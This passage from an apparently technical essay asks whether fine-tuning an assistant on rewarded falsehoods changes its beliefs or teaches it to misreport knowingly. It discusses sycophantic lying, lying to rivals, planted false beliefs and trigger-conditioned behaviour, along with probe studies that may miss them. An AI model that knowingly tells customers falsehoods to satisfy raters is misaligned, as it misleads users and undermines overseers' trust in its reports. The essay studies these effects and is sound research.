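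The bound gives weaker protection against errors about rare events. At depth 51 and with *δ* = 0.1, it allows an error of almost 0.007 on a transition whose probability is 0.001, so an agent could treat that transition as impossible and still meet the bound. Similarly, an assistant could have a false belief about a phone that almost nobody buys and still handle nearly every customer well.

The guarantee also fails when the agent has to reach every goal on the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Rewarding an assistant for a rating given right after its answer resembles this case, while rewarding it when the customer eventually gets a working connection is closer to the case the main theorem covers.

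*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, as long as *δ* is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin on every bet and reveal nothing. The agent also need not observe the environment's true state. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough to recover the model, so the agent need not handle every kind of goal.

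Cifuentes calls the result about hidden states somewhat counterintuitive, since it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. It holds because the goals still refer to the real states. An agent that has to bet on what actually happens must have the right probabilities, even if it never finds out whether it won. When the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

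How developers define success therefore matters for the shopping assistant. The goal "the customer's phone connects to 5G" is about the world, while "the conversation ends with a thank-you" is only about what appears on the screen. Training an assistant on many different goals of the second kind would teach it a lot about conversations but might teach it little about phones.

### Whether evolution favors accurate perception

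Biologists and philosophers have a related dispute about whether natural selection favors accurate perception. Selection rewards an animal for surviving and reproducing, and accurate perception matters only as far as it helps with that. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues argue in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that perception tuned to fitness usually outcompetes accurate perception.

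They compare two strategies an animal could use to choose between options it senses imperfectly. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the option whose estimated state has the higher fitness value. An animal using the "fitness-only" strategy averages fitness over all the possible states, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the higher average. Their example has three foods and two possible sensations.

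| Food | How common | Chance of sensation 1 | Chance of sensation 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Sensation 1 most likely comes from food B, and sensation 2 from food C. The truth strategy therefore prefers sensation 1, since B has a fitness of 4 and C only 3. But sensation 2 comes from the rare and excellent food A one time in five, compared with one time in thirteen for sensation 1. The average fitness is 6.6 for sensation 2 and 5 for sensation 1, so the truth strategy always picks the worse option.

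Prakash and colleagues' theorem generalizes this. Over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy is at least (|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1), where |*X*| is the number of possible sensations. This bound is one third for 4 sensations and 98% for 100. In an evolutionary competition, the dominated strategy goes extinct.

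The truth strategy in this contest is seriously handicapped, however, because it commits to a single best guess and discards everything else the animal could infer. The fitness-only strategy uses the full set of correct probabilities. The theorem is therefore much stronger evidence against acting on a best guess than against having accurate information.

An animal can replace the probabilities with an inherited preference for sensation 2 only if it has a single goal. Suppose the animal gets sick and needs a substance found only in food B, which is then worth 10 points. Sensation 1 is now worth 6.9 points on average and sensation 2 only 2, so the inherited preference leads to the wrong choice. The probabilities of the three foods lead to the right choice for both goals.

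Prakash and colleagues consider changing fitness functions, and reply that both strategies face the same function at any given moment, so the theorem applies at each moment separately. This argument works if the animal can adjust its strategy to its current needs. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ask what happens if perception stays the same while the goals change.

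The simulated animals see 11 amounts of a resource in two colors, red and green. Each animal inherits an assignment of colors to amounts and cannot change it. A perceptual system counts as veridical, or true to the world, if each color covers an unbroken range, such as red for amounts 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. A system tuned to a single goal might use green for moderate amounts and red for both extremes, because moderate amounts are best for that goal and the extremes are equally bad. The animals know their current goal and choose the color that is better on average for it. Each population has 1,000 animals and evolves for 1,500 generations, with occasional mutations. The best performers leave more offspring.

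Veridical perception prevailed in only 8% of simulations with one goal, 12% with five goals, over half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. It prevailed this often even though about 99% of the possible color assignments were not veridical, which biased both the starting populations and the mutations against it.

The variety of goals mattered as much as their number. Veridical perception prevailed in about 10% of simulations when two goals rewarded nearly the same amounts, 91% when the goals overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by a tenth. This fits Grimm and colleagues' result that a task adds no constraint if it follows from tasks the agent already has.

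Berke and colleagues' result depends on perceptual capacity being limited. They note that if an animal could perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension could specialize in one task and none would have to represent the world accurately. They also assume that similar amounts of a resource bring similar rewards, whereas Prakash and colleagues' theorem covers fitness functions without this pattern.

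A large language model has far more than two colors to work with, so it might avoid the pressure by storing a separate record of the phone for each task, such as sales, comparisons and repairs. Sharing a single record saves capacity, which is also a premise of the capacity argument. But if most of the tasks that share the record depend on the truth, a true record plus an exception for sales uses the least capacity. A shortage of capacity can therefore preserve a true record or eliminate it, depending on what the other tasks reward.

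### Facts that no task protects

Broad competence preserves a fact only if some trained task depends on it. A model can excel at physics and programming and still get an isolated fact wrong, such as an obscure person's birth date, so general competence is weak evidence about a particular belief. A more useful question is which other answers would get worse if that belief were false.

The scores on those other answers must also depend on the truth. Suppose the customers who rate the sales answers also rate the assistant's comparisons, and they believe the phone supports 5G. They will then prefer a list of 5G phones that includes it. The comparison task then rewards the same falsehood as the sales task, and competence at pleasing customers favors the false belief.

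If developers later fine-tune the assistant on sales answers alone, there are no comparison or repair tasks to penalize a mistake. The true belief from pretraining may survive because nothing has overwritten it, but training no longer reinforces it.

Even when the information survives, the model may not use it when it answers. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An investigator could work out the probabilities from an agent's responses even if the agent had learned a good response to each goal separately. Likewise, a language model could contain enough information to recover the truth about 5G while its sales answer comes from a habit of saying "yes".

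The theorem also covers only what an agent does in pursuit of its goals, not how it answers direct questions. An assistant could sell every customer who wants 5G a phone that has it, and still answer "yes" when asked whether a phone without 5G supports it.

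## What a gradient update changes when the rewarded answer is false

Training makes many small changes to a particular set of starting weights, so the result depends on those weights as well as on how much capacity each possible finished model uses and how much capability it loses. The capacity and capability arguments compare only the finished models. A model with just two adjustable numbers, devised here as an illustration, can show both effects. Its values do not come from any real system.

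### A model with two parameters

Let *b* be the assistant's belief about whether the phone supports 5G, where 1 is the truth (it doesn't) and −1 is the falsehood. The assistant's report is

*r* = *b* + *v*

where *v* is an override, meaning anything that changes what the assistant says without changing *b*. The assistant starts out honest, with *b* = 1 and *v* = 0, but raters want *r* = −1. Training minimizes

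(*b* + *v* + 1)² + *K*(*b* − 1)² + *Lv*²

The first term is the raters' dissatisfaction. *K* is the capability pressure from other tasks. *L* is the capacity needed to keep the report different from the belief. A completely internalized falsehood has *b* = −1 and *v* = 0, while a complete knowing misreport has *b* = 1 and *v* = −2.

For any given belief, setting the derivative with respect to *v* to zero gives the best override:

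*v* = −(*b* + 1)/(1 + *L*)

Substituting this into the loss leaves an expression in *b* alone:

*c*(*b* + 1)² + *K*(*b* − 1)², where *c* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The first term pulls the belief toward the falsehood with strength *c*, and the second pulls it toward the truth with strength *K*. The minimum is at

*b* = (*K* − *c*)/(*K* + *c*)

With *L* = 0.1, *c* is about 0.09, and the results are as follows.

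| Capability pressure *K* | Belief *b* | Override *v* | Report *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.80 | −0.18 | −0.98 |
| 0.09 (equal to *c*) | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −1.67 | −0.83 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −1.79 | −0.82 |

All four reports are clearly false and would look much the same to a rater, but the beliefs range from mostly false to almost entirely true. The crossover comes at *K* = *c*, where the two pulls are equal and the belief ends up halfway between them. When *L* is small, *c* is almost equal to *L*, so the belief stays on the true side as long as the penalty for a wrong belief on other tasks is larger than the penalty for the capacity an override uses.

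If an override takes up only a tiny fraction of a large model, as the storage estimates suggest, *L* should be very small. With *L* = 0.001, even a capability pressure of 0.01 keeps the belief at 0.82. However much capacity the override uses, *c* can never exceed 1, because the assistant can also disappoint the raters. A capability pressure above 1 therefore keeps the belief on the true side regardless of how much capacity the override needs.

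The capacity argument holds completely only when *K* is exactly zero. The belief then ends at −1 for any positive *L*, though this may take a long time.

### Fine-tuning on the false answer alone

Suppose developers fine-tune a finished model only on sales answers, with no penalty on overrides. Then *K* and *L* are both zero, and every combination with *b* + *v* = −1 satisfies the raters perfectly, whether the model has internalized the falsehood, is knowingly misreporting, or is doing some of each.

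Which of these solutions training reaches depends on where it starts and how easily each number changes the report. To represent the second factor, let

*r* = *b* + *gv*

where *g* is the strength of the override. A model that has already learned to write as someone who tells people what they want to hear has a large *g*, because a small change in *v* has a large effect on what it says.

The derivative of the loss is 2(*r* + 1) with respect to *b* and 2*g*(*r* + 1) with respect to *v*. Gradient descent therefore moves *v* by *g* units for every unit it moves *b*, and together these change the report by 1 + *g*² units. The report has to move 2 units, from 1 to −1, so the belief ends at

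*b* = 1 − 2/(1 + *g*²)

The belief ends at 0 with *g* = 1 and at −0.8 with *g* = 1/3. With *g* = 3, it ends at 0.8, because the override accounts for 90% of the change in the report. A model that already has a strong "say what is wanted" feature therefore changes its belief less.

Gradient descent ends here because this is the solution closest to the starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result that, in least-squares problems with more unknowns than constraints, gradient descent from zero with very small steps finds the solution whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares. By the same reasoning, descent from any other starting point finds the solution nearest to that point. A new assistant with no belief either way (*b* = 0) and *g* = 1 would end at *b* = −0.5, while the assistant that began with the truth ends at *b* = 0.

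The result also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a widely used one, rescales updates so that each weight moves by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. In the two-parameter model, *b* and *v* would then move equally far, and with *g* = 3 the belief would end at 0.5 instead of 0.8.

If we restore a small capacity cost and use ordinary gradient descent with *L* = 0.1 and *g* = 1, the belief falls quickly to about 0 while the report is becoming false, then drifts toward −1 about 40 times more slowly. So the capacity argument may be right about where a very long training run would end but wrong about where a short fine-tuning run stops.

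Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, prove a related result for a simple network in which each input's coefficient is a product of two weights. Among the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the lowest penalty, and the penalty on an input is generally lower if the network relied on that input in pretraining. A strong override in the two-parameter model is like an input the network relied on in pretraining, since it is an easy way to change the report. The effect depends on the scale of the initial weights, and at some scales pretraining doesn't affect which solution the network reaches. Anguita and colleagues also reset the network's output before fine-tuning, so their theory covers how features are reused, not whether particular answers survive.

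### Reusing what the model already has

Real models seem to learn some new behaviors by strengthening features they already have. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that required it to infer something the examples never stated. In one task, the answer in every example was the riskier of two options, and the researchers tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, the examples gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model had to identify the unnamed city.

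When the researchers trained an adapter on a single layer, it added nearly the same direction to the activations on every token, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers to add to the activations. Steering vectors that the researchers trained directly did at least as well as the adapters on both tasks. The researchers suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses it in many tasks, so fine-tuning only has to push the activations toward it.

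*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics, where steering vectors improved performance nearly as much as full fine-tuning for most combinations of model and dataset. The paper takes this as evidence that the models already had the necessary skills, but this assumes a steering vector can only amplify existing features.

A single added direction could still change a belief. In the city task, Wang and colleagues added the vector only to the tokens of the city's code name, and the model could then answer other factual questions about the city. The vector had changed what the model took the name to refer to. For the risky choices, they added the vector to the last token before the answer, which is closer to an override. A simple change to the shopping assistant could similarly affect either how it represents the phone or how it begins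 its answers.

The two-parameter model also leaves out context, since its override applies to every question. A real override can apply only to customers, and this condition was the only part of a knowing misreport that clearly required extra storage. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it may require very little. They trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and found that adding one vector in the same place on every prompt was enough to produce this behavior on new examples. They offer a preliminary explanation that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, whose existing representation then pushes the model toward risk. However, the model could not reliably report that it had a trigger.

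### Which solution the optimizer prefers

Even if a narrow solution takes little capacity, training may not find it. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in one area, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarize earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction in their activations.

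Zhang and colleagues tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule when they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that was meaningfully better behaved in general at the same or lower training loss. The runs may all have found the same solution, or they may have found several solutions with the same problem. The test covered only one model and one dataset.

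If false sales answers work the same way, training might most easily produce an assistant that misstates facts to everyone. Its comparisons and repair advice would then contain the same errors, which could look like evidence of a false belief. An investigator could tell a broad override from a changed belief only by finding a task that the override does not affect.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the starting point matters in real models. The activations that each test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well the models behaved on those questions afterward.

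Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the distance by the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after training:

KL = Σ *π*₀(*y*) · log(*π*₀(*y*)/*π*(*y*))

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before training, *π*(*y*) is its probability afterward, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains on the new task, but models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning had much larger losses.

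Across both methods, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. A curve fitted to the two explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it learns from answers the model already gives. When the researchers fine-tuned the image classifier on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Keeping the shift in answers small therefore protects existing knowledge, and either method can do this.

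This is only indirect evidence about belief, because two versions of the assistant that say "yes" equally often have the same KL divergence on the sales question, even if their beliefs differ. A preference for small divergence favors the knowing misreport only to the extent that it also limits changes on other tasks.

Reversing a confident answer also takes a large shift under any method. If an assistant goes from saying "no" 99% of the time to saying "yes" 99% of the time, the divergence is about 4.5, using natural logarithms. If it starts evenly split and ends at the same 99% "yes", the divergence is about 1.6. Training may therefore be least likely to change a true belief when the assistant was already inclined to give the false answer.

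*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports simulations with bell curves in which supervised fine-tuning could forget less than reinforcement learning when the initial distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning forgot less when there were several peaks, which the paper describes as closer to real language models. But an assistant that is nearly certain whether this phone has 5G looks more like the single-peak case on that question.

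### The truth direction before and after post-training

A real model's belief about the phone is spread over many weights rather than stored as a single number, and researchers can observe only its effects on activations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined these effects in pretrained models and in versions that post-training had turned into assistants. For each version, they calculated a truth direction, the difference between its average activations on true and false statements.

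The truth directions in the pretrained model and the finished assistant were nearly the same. When tested on the assistant, a truth probe fitted to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy within 4 percentage points of a probe fitted to the assistant itself on each of six datasets. Adding the pretrained model's direction to the assistant's activations flipped its judgments of "true" and "false" about as well as adding the assistant's own direction. The results were similar for Mistral-7B.

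To find where the models stored facts, Du and colleagues replaced activations from a false statement with those from a true one and recorded which replacements changed the model's verdict. The patterns before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always changed the verdict when inserted into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations of knowledge and added new ones.

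The refusal direction changed much more. Adding the assistant's refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. So post-training can change a behavior substantially while leaving the truth direction in place, much as training in the two-parameter model can change *v* more than *b*.

However, Du and colleagues studied ordinary post-training, which isn't designed to reward falsehoods. A model's beliefs could also change while the direction that separates true statements from false ones stays the same. For example, training could move the claim that the phone supports 5G from the false side to the true side. Probes fitted to thousands of other statements would still work, and the average results would barely change.

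Post-training seems to alter how models represent one kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch from the model's original answer to the user's as sycophantic lying. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on the pretrained versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions.

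A probe fitted to the sycophantic answers themselves scored above 0.95 on the 70B chat model, so the model does represent the difference between giving in and standing by its answer, but along a different direction from ordinary truth and falsehood. This could be the trace of an override that post-training has strengthened. The probe could also be detecting agreement with the user and contain little information about what the model believes. Either way, a probe fitted to plain facts is less likely to catch an assistant that misreports to please a customer.

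### Covering the truth first and losing it later

The two-parameter model stops changing once its report matches the rewarded answer, but real training keeps changing the weights. Whether fine-tuning hides knowledge or overwrites it may therefore depend on how long the training lasts.

Earlier studies mostly found that training hides knowledge without erasing it. Du and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues showed that a model trained to avoid toxic language kept the components that promote it and learned to bypass them. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2025 for the view that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of ability.

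Results from training on false facts are more mixed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B on statements such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", then asking about each fact in several ways. The answers below are for facts the model knew before this training.

| Answers after training | Share of known facts |
|---|---|
| Both the true and the false answer | 37.2% |
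| Only the false answer | 29.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% |
| Only the true answer | 12.2% |

For about half of the facts, the model still gave the true answer to at least some questions. For the rest, these results cannot show whether the model had lost the true answer or merely stopped giving it, because they cover only its outputs.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured both what a model outputs and what it represents. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But when one appeared in the input, they still treated it as equivalent to the expansions that remained, and could use it to predict what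 came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, *η*. The time the model took to suppress an expansion was proportional to 1/*η*, as expected from a steady push in one direction. The time it took to lose the expansion's representation was proportional to 1/*η*², which fits random movements accumulating from batch to batch. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as long and loss of the representation a hundred times as long. When the researchers removed the push against expansions the model had already suppressed, the representations still faded on the same schedule.

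If the same process affects facts, it is more likely to degrade the model's record of the truth than to replace it with the falsehood, because random movement does not favor either answer. An assistant could end up with no usable record of whether the phone has 5G and still say "yes".

Penalties on the weights changed when the representations were lost, but not when the initial suppression occurred. Strong enough weight decay destroyed the representations sooner, which gives the capacity argument some support. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights delayed or even prevented the loss of the representations, so developers could use this penalty to preserve them.

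Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterward. When they fine-tuned larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, on particular code formats, the pattern appeared only in limited cases.

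These experiments restricted what a model could say without rewarding anything that contradicted its knowledge. When the researchers introduced new grammar rules instead, the models went through a more complicated cycle of forgetting and relearning. The researchers left that cycle for later work and did not test reinforcement learning.

Learning one fact can also damage a model's knowledge of others, an effect that cannot appear in a model with a single belief. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes false answers after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to the model forgetting facts it already knew.

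Continuing to train a model on a fact can keep the model from forgetting it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model knew before fine-tuning. At any given point in training, the model was 90% less likely to lose a pair if the training data included it. But that training reinforced the correct answer directly. Capability pressure would have to preserve the model's knowledge of the truth about 5G through other tasks, while the sales training rewards the opposite answer.

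## What fine-tuning on false statements does to belief

The most direct way to teach a model a falsehood is to fine-tune it on text that states the falsehood. The shopping assistant's developers could write thousands of answers saying that the phone supports 5G and train the model on them. In experiments, this kind of training has led models to internalize some falsehoods and to state others while apparently knowing they were false. Sometimes the same false claim has produced both results.

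### Planting a claim through documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers implant a claim by training a model on many generated documents that take the claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including the reasons for it and its consequences. Another model then listed types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), and wrote and revised documents of those types. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document helped keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

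The researchers compared this fine-tuning with two methods that take less compute. One was a prompt asserting the claim, the most effective of 20 versions written by a model. The other was knowledge editing. They judged all three methods by belief depth, which measures whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

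Editing did poorly on all three tests. It often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim but not the others, which is consistent with the work on ripple effects. Prompting failed mainly when the models were challenged. Models trained on documents did well on all three for most claims, and in debate they often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

Slocum and colleagues also planted six of these claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its belief in the claims. In one case the model acknowledged that people commonly recommend 350 °F for cakes, but still chose the planted figure of 450 °F. So a model can internalize a falsehood while retaining the correct information, which it no longer relies on. It therefore doesn't save the space that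 the capacity argument predicts it would.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. The table shows whether the researchers' strictest probes could distinguish the planted claims from true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
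| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

Detection alone doesn't prove disbelief, but the models' behavior also changed with how plausible the false claims were. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when researchers asked it to find the error in a passage stating it. Calling this either belief or disbelief without naming the task would be misleading.

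### Belief that depends on the prompt

Planting each claim this way takes a separate training run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. The researchers put each training claim between the tags, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They then tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training. They counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned that the claim came from the prompt.

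By this count, the original Qwen3-8B believed new claims 9% of the time on simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 different claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about a claim's consequences, and on rough estimates that depended on the claim, the trained model came close to models trained on documents about that one claim, except for claims about events after the end of its original training data.

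The model's belief was weaker when a user asked it to reconsider and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. It maintained the claim more often than a model that only had the claim in its prompt, but less often than one trained on documents about the claim.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a network's intermediate activations make the model more likely to produce, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared strongly when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly for a false claim between the tags than for a true one.

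The lens shows no sign of disbelief, even though the model abandons the claim fairly easily. This may be because the model has learned a general rule to treat whatever is between the tags as true, and a user's objection gives it a reason to stop applying that rule, whereas a model trained on thousands of documents about one claim has no such rule.

The learning rate affected whether the model believed the false claims only when they were tagged in the prompt. All three rates tested produced the same level of belief within 64 steps when the tagged claim was in the prompt. Only the lowest rate left the model's belief unchanged when the claim was absent, while at the two higher rates the model started to believe the false claims even without the tags. A falsehood that the shopping assistant's developers mean only for customers could affect its other work in the same way.

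The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the claim without mentioning the tags. This raised the measured rate of belief, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tags.

Models trained on documents about a single claim also became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, while their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The model trained on many tagged claims kept most of this ability. Standard benchmarks may therefore fail to detect the damage that a false belief does to a model's other knowledge.

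### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong answers instead of documents. They had a model answer questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports incorrectly, then rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong the answers were, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For a trivia question about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer was Madrid, and the worst said the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

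The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level of error in each subject, using only the questions and the wrong answers. They then measured how often each copy gave misaligned (roughly, harmful or deceptive) answers to unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. General capabilities remained largely intact, so ordinary damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase.

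This is emergent misalignment, but the training data contained nothing harmful. The more firmly the model disbelieved the answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became. This correlation was stronger than 0.8 in all four subjects on one set of unrelated questions and stronger than 0.7 on another.

Different measures gave different results on whether the models had come to believe the wrong answers. In free-form answers to new questions, each model was about as wrong as its training data. Its multiple-choice probabilities, measured with the options rotated to cancel out any preference for a particular letter, still favored the truth. As the training data became more wrong, the truth probe became worse at separating the trained answers from the truth.

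The multiple-choice result indicates that the models knowingly gave wrong answers, but the probe suggests that training had moved them some way toward internalizing those answers. Neither measure shows whether a model would use a wrong answer in another task, such as planning a trip to the Eiffel Tower.

The multiple-choice result is hard to explain unless the models still had the information needed to recognize the right answer. The probe result has an alternative explanation, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret number, either 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies can't distinguish the truth from the rewarded answer, because the two are always the same there.

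In a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to rivals every time, such a probe ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards in conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 0.006 (guessing gives 0.5). A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations did encode the truth. Probes fitted to plain statements have a similar weakness, so if one shifts toward the trained answers, it may be tracking what the model is about to say.

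Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains results from other studies. The game states the secret number in the prompt, so the successful probe may just be detecting a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. The same doubt would apply to the shopping assistant if a probe on its activations began to classify "this phone supports 5G" as true.

### The same falsehood as an instruction and as a story

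Developers rarely train models on absurd arithmetic, but they do update particular facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore took 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B firmly believed and taught it the opposite of each. For example, they taught it that Britain voted to stay in the European Union in 2016 and that the German parliament rejected cannabis legalization.

The researchers generated the training answers for each claim in two ways. In the instructed version, a prompt told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the story version, a prompt described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true. They removed the prompts before training, so both versions trained the model only on ordinary questions and confident false answers.

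To measure how much of the original belief survived, they ran a truth probe on statements of the true and false versions of each fact:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, which makes the results comparable across facts. Surviving belief is positive if the probe still ranks the truth above the falsehood and negative if it now ranks the falsehood higher.

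All the fine-tuned models stated the false claims. Among those trained on the instructed version, the models with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on the other. The story version left most models with negative surviving belief. It also caused less misalignment than the instructed version for all 12 facts on one question set and for 11 on the other, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria. The difference was very small for a few facts.

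Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model seems to become misaligned because it states things it doesn't believe. If so, an assistant that learned to tell customers something about 5G that it represented as false could become less trustworthy on unrelated subjects, while an assistant that sincerely believed the claim would be less affected. This effect would also be hard to anticipate from the training data. Two automated content filters flagged at most about 2% of the false answers in either version, compared with at least three-quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

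However, the two experiments agree less than this conclusion suggests. In the experiment on levels of wrongness, the probe separated the trained answers from the truth less well as the answers became more wrong, and the models trained on the most wrong answers were the most misaligned. In the experiment on single facts, the probe separated truth from falsehood best in the most misaligned models. If the probe measures belief, misalignment went with more belief in the trained answers in the first experiment and less in the second. The researchers explain the first result by the conflict between the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities, but in the single-fact experiment they measured surviving belief with the probe alone.

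The two kinds of training data also differed in more than their effect on belief. The instruction to assert a claim and never qualify it may have affected how the answers were written. For seven of the facts, the researchers compared the data along directions in the model's activations, taken before fine-tuning, that correspond to character traits. The instructed answers scored as more sycophantic for all seven, although the researchers warn that this may just reflect how they worded the instruction. A model trained on these answers could have learned their compliant manner and become misaligned for that reason.

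Belief didn't fully determine misalignment either. At the same level of surviving belief, the instructed version generally produced more misalignment. The model for one fact, about Pluto, was more misaligned than the trend predicted, and the researchers excluded it when comparing the two versions' trends. All of these results are correlations. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation on Qwen and Gemma models. Training on synthetic documents, which can produce deeper belief, might change the pattern.

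### When false answers have no wider effect

Another experiment found much less spillover from false answers. Researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B reason about whether a man or a woman had written each of 400 blog posts and commit to an answer, which was wrong 29% of the time. They fine-tuned some copies on transcripts with wrong answers and others on transcripts with right ones, then tested them for dishonesty on unrelated subjects, such as topics the Chinese government censors. The training changed the models' behavior, but right and wrong answers had nearly the same effect.

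The model may have been mistaken about those authors, in which case it learned nothing about lying. The researchers therefore selected 34 wrong answers that came with persuasive reasoning. In 74% of these cases, a probe identified the author's true gender from the model's activations before the model began to reason. Training on these 34 answers had slightly more effect on the censorship questions, but no effect on a test of lying under pressure.

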